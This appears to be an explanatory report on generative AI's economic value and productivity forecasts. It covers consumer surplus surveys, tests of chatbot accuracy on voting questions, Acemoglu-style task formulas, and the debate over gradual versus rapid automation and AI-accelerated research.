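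The median user would accept about $11, but the average is $124.50. A few very high values can cause a gap like this. If five people would accept $2, $5, $11, $100 and $500, their median is $11 and their average is about $124. The total for the country uses the average:

*$124.50 a month × 115.33 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year*

By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, up 58% in a year, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the latest increase came from new users. The July total equals about 0.5% of US GDP.

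The total depends heavily on the roughly 12% of users who refused even $500. The calculation values AI at $500 for each of them, so they account for about $60 of the $124.50 average (0.12 × $500). The true value could be higher, since some of them might refuse $1,000 too. It could also be much lower, because the question was hypothetical and they gave up no real money by refusing. If every user valued AI at the median, the total for March would be only about $16 billion.

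Economists also can't simply add the estimate to GDP as a net benefit to society. Nearly half of the users surveyed use AI for work, so output or pay may already include part of its value to them. The estimate leaves out costs to other people, such as higher prices for computers and electricity. Changes in the estimate over time are more reliable than its level, since respondents probably exaggerate by about the same amount in each survey.

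### Chatbots and voting questions

About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users, or about a fifth of all adults, search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026, NPR). Yet in a National Conference on Citizenship survey reported in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, Washington Post), two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. The surveys may differ on whether to count the AI summaries that search engines now show above their results.

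Before the November 2026 midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products on questions voters ask. By late October, the test covered 151,872 answers about 63 contested races (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% of answers had an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's reporting, gives error rates of one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got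 comparable results on the ordinary website.

The error rate voters face depends on which chatbot they use. In the March survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 81% of AI users used ChatGPT and 19% used Claude, so the error rate a typical user encounters may be closer to ChatGPT's.

Chatbots did worse when they had to compile a whole ballot. The Washington Post asked six of them to make voter guides for addresses in every American county. Across more than 3,000 guides, they failed to give the congressional district 48% of the time. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. Many errors came from inaccurate websites that seemed to be partly AI-written, so one system's mistakes can end up in another's answers.

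These tests measure the quality of answers, not how many people acted on a wrong one. A voter who gets a wrong date from a chatbot but checks it on the county's website loses only a few minutes. The tests also don't show whether people would have found better information without AI.

### What people expect from AI

In March 2026, 64% of the AI users surveyed by Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought job automation unlikely, 20% thought it very or somewhat likely and 16% didn't know. The survey left out people who don't use AI, who may be more worried. In education, more than 70% of American parents and teachers surveyed by the Center for Democracy and Technology were concerned about AI weakening students' academic skills, according to Strömberg and colleagues.

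Such answers show people's attitudes, not how many jobs AI will automate or how much students are learning. At Middlebury, students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their final test scores by 25.5 percentage points. Students who had been allowed to use AI guessed 3.0 points, and the measured gain was 3.9.

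## Growth projections built from task evidence

Economists can forecast AI's effect on the whole economy from evidence about single tasks. They estimate how much of the economy's work AI will affect and how much it will cut the cost of that work, then multiply the two. Most published forecasts use this method, yet they range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year over the next decade, according to the economists Haskel and Corrado. After ten years, the low figure would raise output per hour by about 1%, and the high one by about 41%.

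### Hulten's theorem

The method rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In its simplest form,

*gain in the economy's TFP ≈ share of GDP spent on the affected tasks × cost saving on those tasks*

If a country spends 2% of its GDP on bookkeeping and AI makes bookkeeping 10% cheaper, the country can produce everything it did before with 0.2% fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.2%. Forecasters don't need to know which firms use the bookkeepers, because the amount people pay for a service already reflects how much it matters to the economy. The approximation works best for small changes, since a large one would alter the spending shares in the formula.

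### Acemoglu's 0.66%

The best-known low forecast comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplied three numbers:

*19.9% of GDP exposed × 23% of that profitable to automate × 14.4% cost saving ≈ 0.66% over ten years*

The exposure figure uses GPT-4's ratings from the study by Eloundou and colleagues. Acemoglu counted a task only if AI could affect more than half of its activities, weighted occupations by their total pay, and assumed that the share of pay equals the share of GDP.

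The 23% figure is the weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, which found that American firms could profitably automate 23% of the tasks such software could do. Acemoglu applied it to all AI because there was no other estimate, and warned that this was "not an innocuous step". Multiplied by the exposure figure, it implies that AI will affect only 4.6% of the economy within ten years. The calculation also leaves out any fall in the price of AI over that time.

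The 14.4% cost saving is based on two of the early experiments, the writing trial (40% less time) and the customer support study (14% more problems solved per hour), which average 27%. The two results are in different units, but converting the second to time saved per problem (12%) lowers the average only to 26%. Wages are only part of a task's cost, and reducing the 27% to 14.4% implies that they make up about 53% of it.

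### Changing one input at a time

The table replaces one of Acemoglu's inputs in each row and leaves the others alone.

| Input changed | Acemoglu's value | New value | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.66% |
| Share of GDP exposed | 19.9% | 40% | 1.3% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 80% | 2.3% |
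| Share of work affected | 4.6% | 6.3% (US work hours with AI, spring 2026) | 0.9% |
| Saving in labour | 27% | 26% (US workers' estimates, spring 2026) | 0.6% |
| Saving in labour | 27% | 80% (Claude's estimate) | 2.0% |

The 40% comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, which otherwise follows Acemoglu closely. The higher shares of tasks that are profitable to automate take cheaper computing into account.

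American workers already use AI for a larger share of their hours than the 4.6% of the economy that Acemoglu expected it to affect by the mid-2030s. The comparison is rough, because an hour spent using AI isn't the same as an hour's worth of affected tasks, but adoption has clearly exceeded his assumption. The time savings, however, are almost exactly what he took from the 2023 trials. Workers in the Real-Time Population Survey estimate that AI saves them 2.2 hours for every 6.3 hours they use it, so the same work would have taken 8.5 hours without AI, a saving of 26%.

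AI's share of American work hours has risen by about 1.1 percentage points a year since 2024. If it kept rising at that pace, it would reach about 15% in 2034. If AI also saved as much on costs as Acemoglu estimates, the productivity gain would be 2.2% over the decade, or about 0.2 percentage points a year. That is more than three times his forecast but still much less than the computer boom of the 1990s added.

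### The same formula, ten times the answer

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the research:

*60% exposed × 50% profitable × 40% labour saving × 57% labour share ≈ 6.8% over ten years*

That is 0.68 points of TFP growth a year. Their 60% comes from a study that rated the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. It measures the share of work exposed, which they assume is close to the share of GDP. The 50% assumes that computing gets 22% cheaper every year. For the labour saving, they averaged the two experiments Acemoglu used and the web server trial of GitHub Copilot (56% less time), which Acemoglu had left out because its task was so narrow. Their estimate ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, depending on which studies they use for each input.

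The main estimate implies that AI will affect 30% of the economy's work within ten years. That is about twice as much as the recent trend in work hours suggests, so adoption would have to speed up a lot.

Aghion and Bunel also made a forecast without task data. If AI raises productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 percentage points a year, and if it matches computers in the US around 2000, it will add 0.8. This assumes that AI's effect will be similar in size to that of those technologies, which is what a forecast needs to establish.

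### Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations

Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* draws its time savings from ordinary use instead of trials. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut that time by about 80%. Anthropic then weighted the savings by each task's share of the occupation's working time and by the occupation's share of total pay, and assumed no savings on tasks that didn't appear in the conversations. Anthropic projects that if the whole economy adopted current models over ten years, annual growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points for labour productivity and 1.1 points for TFP.

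Labour productivity growth of 1.8 points a year is 15 times Acemoglu's figure of 0.12, mostly because the gain on each affected task is about six times his. In the formula, a fivefold speedup is a gain of 161% (the natural logarithm of 5), so a total gain of 18% over the decade means that AI affects about 11% of paid work, which is 2.4 times Acemoglu's share.

The time savings are the least certain part of the projection. Claude has no record of the time people spend checking and rewriting its output after the conversation ends, and the trials Anthropic lists found savings of 14% to 56%, or none. Anthropic compared Claude's time estimates with the recorded times for 1,000 software tasks. The estimates were only slightly worse than the developers' own at telling long tasks from short ones, but were too high overall.

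Anthropic (2026) revisited the calculation in January with a million conversations and made two corrections. One accounted for Claude's failures by multiplying each task's gain by its estimated success rate. This cut the earlier 1.8 points to 1.2 for chat conversations and 1.0 for companies that connect Claude to their own software.

The other correction accounts for how workers respond when one task gets faster. The basic formula assumes that someone who can write reports five times as fast will write five times as many, but a teacher who plans lessons faster doesn't teach more classes. When Anthropic assumed that tasks in a job are hard to swap for one another, the gain fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points, or between 0.6 and 0.8 with the success rates included. When it assumed that workers can easily shift towards whatever AI speeds up most, the gain rose to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

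Anthropic says in a footnote that it counted only tasks that appeared in at least 200 of the million conversations, and that it chose this cut-off because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year. The new sample therefore doesn't independently confirm the old result. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would give about 5 points a year. Nobody knows how much weight to give a task that appears in one conversation in 50,000.

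### From hours saved to output

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) estimate productivity gains from the time workers say AI has already saved them. Their survey asks AI users how many more hours they would have needed to finish the same work without it, and they count everyone else's savings as zero. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, they report that users saved 5.4% of their hours in late 2024, which would make the whole workforce 1.1% more productive. In a later round, the savings were 1.6% of all American work hours and the estimated productivity gain since ChatGPT's release was 1.3%, according to SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy*.

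In the later round, each 1% of hours saved therefore translated into about 0.8% more output per hour. At that rate, the 2.2% of hours saved in spring 2026 would raise output per hour by 1.8% over three and a half years, or about 0.5 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's forecast for the whole decade amounts to 1.2%.

If workers are right about how much time they save and use all of it productively, the gain to the American economy already exceeds Acemoglu's ten-year forecast. If they use only a quarter of it productively, the gain so far is about 0.45%, or 0.13 percentage points a year, which is in line with his forecast. METR found that programmers misjudged their own speed, which is a reason to favor the lower figure.

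### The forecasts side by side

Some of these forecasts are for labour productivity and others for TFP. If firms add equipment in step with output, labour productivity rises by the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income (about 0.6). The table gives extra growth in percentage points a year, and ≈ marks a figure converted this way.

| Forecast or estimate | Labour productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|
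| Acemoglu | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Congressional Budget Office | ≈0.2 | 0.1 |
| Most private forecasters, according to BMO | 0.1–0.3 | ≈0.1–0.2 |
| Hours saved so far, all put to use | 0.5 | ≈0.3 |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | ≈0.5–1.5 | 0.3–0.9 |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | ≈1.1 | 0.68 |
| Aghion and Bunel, past technologies | 0.8–1.3 | ≈0.5–0.8 |
| Anthropic, first estimate | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, with success rates | 1.0–1.2 | ≈0.6–0.7 |
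| Anthropic, with success rates and bottlenecks | 0.6–0.8 | ≈0.4–0.5 |
| Haskel and Corrado | up to 1.0 | ≈0.6 |
| Furman | up to 1.0 | ≈0.6 |

The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares the official budget forecasts for the US Congress, first included a gain from AI in February 2026, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. A smaller gain than forecast would therefore make the government's deficits larger than planned. BMO's *Is the U.S. Productivity Revival Sustainable?* (2026) gives the size of the forecast gain and the range for private forecasters. Filippucci, Gal and Schief, economists at the OECD, extend Acemoglu's method. Haskel and Corrado treat AI as an innovation that firms invest in, as they do in software, and expect a gain of only about 0.3 points a year in Europe, according to MS2Discovery's *AI as an innovation*.

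Furman based his projection on judgement rather than a formula. He told 冯 in July 2026 that American labour productivity growth could rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, and he dismissed the 10% a year that some in Silicon Valley hope for. He could be crediting AI with at most that extra percentage point, since growth has averaged 2.1% since the end of 2019 and he thinks AI has added only about half a point in total over that time. He is optimistic because firms use so little of AI's ability today. He expects that even if the models stopped improving, firms now losing time to experiments would learn from them, and the rest would follow.

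### What the formula leaves out

Hulten's theorem measures the gains from doing existing work at lower cost. It leaves out the value of products that didn't exist before, and Acemoglu acknowledges that new tasks could add more than the cost savings do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that a paper about AI's effect on the whole economy can't set aside the channels that matter most. New tasks can also do harm. Acemoglu's examples include manipulative online services and cyberattacks, which can raise GDP by bringing in revenue while leaving people worse off.

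Faster research is probably the largest omission from these projections. A one-time cut in costs raises growth only until everyone has adopted the technology, but a lasting increase in the flow of ideas would raise growth permanently. Aghion and Bunel point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and to AI that has suggested millions of new materials, which researchers still have to make and test. Aghion and Bunel leave the effect out of their estimate because they can't say how large it is or when it will come.

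Falling AI prices would raise the estimates too. If computing becomes 22% cheaper each year, Aghion and Bunel expect the share of exposed tasks where using AI is profitable to rise from 23% to about 50% in ten years. If it becomes 50% cheaper each year, they expect the share to reach about 80%. Jones and Tonetti describe a further gain that a one-time cost saving leaves out. Suppose a firm gives a $100 job to software that also costs $100. It saves nothing at first, but if the software gets 3% cheaper each year and the worker's wage stays the same, the job costs $74 after ten years. Jones and Tonetti find that machines have historically improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than the people they replace. Further price declines matter less where AI is already cheap. If AI does $1,000 of work for $50, lower prices can save at most another $50.

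But work that AI can't speed up limits growth. Suppose households spend $20 of every $100 on services that AI then makes half as expensive. If they buy the same amount as before, those services cost $10 out of a total of $90, or 11%. Halving the price again saves only $5. As AI improves one part of the economy, that part becomes a smaller share of total spending, and growth depends more on nursing, building and other work that has changed little.

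### What economists and forecasters expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). The median respondent in every group expected US GDP to grow 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% that official and private forecasters typically expect over the medium term.

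The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also describes three ways AI might develop by 2030. With slow progress it remains a capable assistant, with moderate progress it can run research laboratories with some human help, and with rapid progress it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. Economists gave moderate progress a 47% chance and rapid progress 14%, which leaves about 39% for slow progress.

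| Economists' median forecast for 2050 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work (62.6% in 2025) | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

The growth figures come from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* and the participation figures from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. An ageing population explains much of the fall in participation, even with slow progress. AI would cause the 4.2-point gap between slow and rapid progress, or roughly 12 million people. The economists were very unsure, and their range for participation under rapid progress ran from 45.5% to 61.0%.

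The economists' forecast of 3.5% growth looks modest for a world in which machines do most things better than people, and it is below the roughly 4% that the US averaged in the postwar boom. AI experts expected 5.3% under the same conditions, so the two groups disagree mainly about how powerful AI would affect the economy and much less about how soon it will arrive. The economists' forecast makes sense if work that AI can't do slows growth in the rest of the economy, but the rapid scenario leaves little such work, apart from jobs that the law or customers reserve for people. Some economists may also have doubted that firms would adopt even very capable AI quickly.

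The survey closed before Claude Fable 5 set its record on the Remote Labor Index, so respondents might now put the chance of rapid progress higher than 14%. Economists who raised their estimate would still forecast far less growth than the AI experts. The economists also thought that, if progress were rapid, retraining would return about 2.8 million people to the labour force and add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth.

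## Arguments that AI is overestimated or underestimated as a disruptor

Two broad positions lie behind the disagreement between economists and AI experts about how much powerful AI would raise growth. On the gradual view, AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adapt slowly. On the rapid view, AI will soon automate most office work, including the research that improves AI, so studies of chatbots from 2023 or 2024 are a poor guide to AI's future effects. Both sides accept most of the same evidence about AI's effects so far.

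### The case for gradual change

The best-known case for the view that AI will change society gradually is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which still allows for large effects. They argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, use lags invention by decades. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

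Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly its effects appear. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for instance, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test, instant discovery would shorten the process by only a third.

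Kapoor and colleagues don't think the eight years are fixed. They want researchers to ask whether regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe. Their view differs from that of AI executives who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to remove such obstacles. It also differs from that of people who want to protect existing professions from change, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

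The history of computing gives some support to the view that AI will affect growth gradually. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. American growth still stayed near 2% a year.

Recent data also fit the argument that AI is overestimated as a disruptor. American workers use AI in only a small part of their working hours, and most executives have seen no effect on sales per employee. A review of job studies for Brookings found that the mix of occupations has changed about as fast since ChatGPT's release as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. It changed faster in the 1940s and 1950s, when Americans were leaving farms.

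But organisations can change quickly. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code less than a year and a half after it became able to run code, whereas factories took decades to switch to electric motors. Software may be a special case, because programmers can build their own tools and a computer can check much of the output. If so, the gradual view could still be right about hospitals, even if it is wrong about software companies.

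Some critics doubt the technology itself. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" and reject the idea that people can recognise the harms and still use them responsibly. The trials in which customer support agents solved more problems with AI count against any claim that the tools don't work, but they don't address Bender and Muldowney's objections to the companies behind the systems or the harms to everyone else. Kapoor and colleagues can accept those trials because they disagree with AI's enthusiasts about how quickly AI will have its effects, not about whether it is useful.

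### The case for rapid automation

The argument for rapid disruption rests on the possibility that AI will improve itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems join the workforce that improves AI, and the larger workforce builds better systems that enlarge it again. Electricity did not help improve itself in this way, though engineers have long used computer chips to design better chips.

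The main evidence that the loop has started comes from Anthropic. METR analysed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff from mid-August to late October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

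Outsiders can't check that estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they say a company has reached this level when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

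These forecasts depend heavily on METR's numbers. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the doubling, a speedup of about 1.7 times (2^0.8). But METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at 1.3 times, AI's speedup would be only about 1.2 times.

The most aggressive version of the forecasters' model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026. They then kept only the simulations that matched this speedup, which produced a median date of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The forecasters also haven't worked out why the model was wrong, and the same fault could distort its predictions for 2027.

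Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. As recently as April, it had called its AI-driven acceleration "well short of" a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

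A shortage of computing power could stop it from compounding, because researchers need computers to run experiments as well as ideas to test. Kwa cites an approximation by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

*speedup in AI research ≈ (gain in researchers' output)^0.55 × (gain in computing power)^0.45*

If computing power stayed the same, researchers would have to get 3.5 times as much done to double the pace of progress, and about 12 times as much to quadruple it. But computing power has been tripling every year, which raises the pace even if researchers get no faster.

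METR's estimate also covers the kind of work that both sides expect AI to do well. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research and write papers on it, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Faster progress on well-specified tasks therefore doesn't show that AI can take over choosing what to research, which the 2027 forecasts require.

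### Full automation and weak links

In their review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek find broad agreement that if AI could do essentially all work, growth would rise dramatically and labour's share of income would shrink, because machines could build more machines without more workers. Wages could rise or fall. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) estimates about an even chance of explosive growth by 2100 if AI automates nearly everything.

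Explosive growth could require much less automation, according to *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). Their model has two feedback loops. Advances in one field of research help other fields, and higher output pays for more research. In a simulation based on recent AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of work in other sectors makes growth accelerate without limit within six years.

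The main counterargument is that the hardest steps limit overall output. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such steps weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much this matters. They suppose that machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes:

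*GDP afterwards ÷ GDP before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))*

Here *s* is the share of GDP that goes to those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | GDP gain from infinitely productive software (2% of GDP) | GDP gain from infinitely productive cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
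|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, at which perfectly automating all cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. The table also shows that at 0.75, the same automation would more than triple GDP.

They also simulate the coming decades with a model in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas allow more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

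The pace of past automation is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how quickly firms had automated tasks, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's figure, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

An economy limited by weak links can still grow very fast for a while. Suppose 5% of tasks always need people and machines become infinitely productive at the other 95%. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, output ends up about 3.6 times as high. After that, it grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If the change takes 50 years, it adds about 2.6 percentage points a year to growth. If it takes 20, it adds about 6.6 points a year, which no rich country has sustained.

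Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to economists treating weak links as serious limits on growth. Much of the remaining disagreement is about speed. Davidson and colleagues also include bottlenecks in their model, but find that these don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Nobody has measured how fast automation is advancing outside software.

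### How far apart the forecast dates are

The AI Futures Project's dates are unusually early. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and successful forecasters between April 20 and May 11, 2026. One question was when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

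The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance implied by their median date gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

The AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance that AI will automate all white-collar work before 2028, while the panel gives only about a 20% chance of its own milestone by 2039. This gap is too large for definitions to explain, although the panel's milestone is demanding. A single hard-to-automate occupation would delay it, and the panel would have to agree that AI had reached it. The panel's members also answered about six months before METR published its findings on Anthropic.

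The AI Futures Project has often changed its forecast dates. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research takes off in 2027. They considered that the most likely year, but their median dates were later. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace all of a company's programmers was late 2029. By April he had moved it to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

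Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed the forecast dates only slightly in August. They admitted that nobody knows what METR time horizon, if any, would be long enough for AI to replace programmers. Three months later, the whole group expected a superhuman researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. Changing a forecast after new evidence is sensible, but changes this large suggest the dates could easily move again.

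### New models and old data

A study of AI's effects describes the tools available during data collection, and those tools may be two generations old by publication.

| Study | Data collected | Published | Leading models at the end of that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group trial | 2023 | 2023 | GPT-4 |
| Danish study of chatbots and pay | Up to December 2024 | 2026 | GPT-4o, o1 |
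| METR's first programming trial | Early 2025 | July 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 |
| Hiring at firms that bought Copilot | Up to June 2025 | 2026 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Executives in four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | 2026 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Stanford payroll study | Up to June 2026 | August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | August to October 2026 | November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 |

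The last column shows what was on sale, but most workers were probably using something weaker. The Brookings review calls any finding from current data a weak signal about the future, because AI could quickly make even a solid result obsolete.

The lag can't explain everything, because the newest surveys still find small effects. METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete rose about fivefold between August 2025 and early 2026, while Americans' use of AI at work and British firms' estimates of their gains from AI grew far more slowly. This gap is probably the best evidence for the gradual view, though organisations that have only started using agents may not have seen the benefits yet.

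### How the predictions have done so far

*AI 2027* is easy to score because it contained many numbers and dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to 75%. They were grading their own forecast, but they published each prediction and result.

| Prediction | Result so far | Verdict |
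|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: 85% on a standard test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annual revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026: under 4% chance that AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November | METR's estimate implies about 1.7 | Too slow, if METR is right |
| Forecasting panel, spring 2026: AI completes 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8 | Almost certainly too slow |
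| Acemoglu: AI affects 4.6% of the economy within ten years | 6.3% of American work hours in spring 2026 | Probably too low |

Enthusiasts expected AI to improve faster in 2025 than it did. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought there was a reasonable case that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by that August. GPT-5 reached that success rate only on tasks of a little over two hours. But METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours within about half a year, so the fast scenario came true late. In 2026, by contrast, the expert panel and the AI Futures Project's model both underestimated how fast AI would improve.

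There is less evidence for judging predictions about jobs. *AI 2027* predicted turmoil in the market for junior software engineers by late 2026. That fits the fall in junior hiring at firms that adopted Copilot, but not the labour market as a whole, where total employment has held up.

Proponents of the gradual view made fewer dated predictions, so their view is harder to prove wrong. They generally expected that impressive models would have little effect on national productivity or unemployment in 2025 and 2026, and this has held. Their claim that AI does much worse on open-ended work has also held in the few tests so far.

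The best-known warning about jobs came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Unemployment was near 4% a year later, but the five years run until May 2030.

The 19% gap in young people's employment in the Stanford payroll study can be used as a rough check on Amodei's warning. The gap widened by four points between July 2025 and June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030, well short of half, even if AI had caused all of it. Unemployment of 10% would require about ten million more Americans to be out of work. The trend would have to speed up a great deal for the warning to come true, and Amodei argues that it will.

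### Evidence that fits both views

Many of the facts cited in this debate can't settle it, because both sides would have predicted them. Weak growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is consistent with a technology that takes decades to spread, but also with the early part of the productivity J-curve and with AI transforming a few laboratories before it reaches other businesses. Stable total employment doesn't settle the debate either, since those who expect rapid disruption expect most of it after 2026.

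Rising benchmark scores don't settle whether AI is overestimated or underestimated as a disruptor. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, particularly at tasks with checkable answers. Claude writing most of Anthropic's code is consistent with their view, because code can be checked. Heavy spending on data centres shows that investors expect large returns, but investors also expected large returns from railways and telecoms, and many lost money.

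Even national growth figures may take a long time to show which view is right. In Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, growth is almost the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or some tasks always need people. Their computer-industry version is easier to test because it predicts growth above 6% by 2030.

Tests of open-ended work should provide an answer sooner. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research test regularly with newer models. If a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, reviewers should start accepting the papers these models write well before the end of that year.
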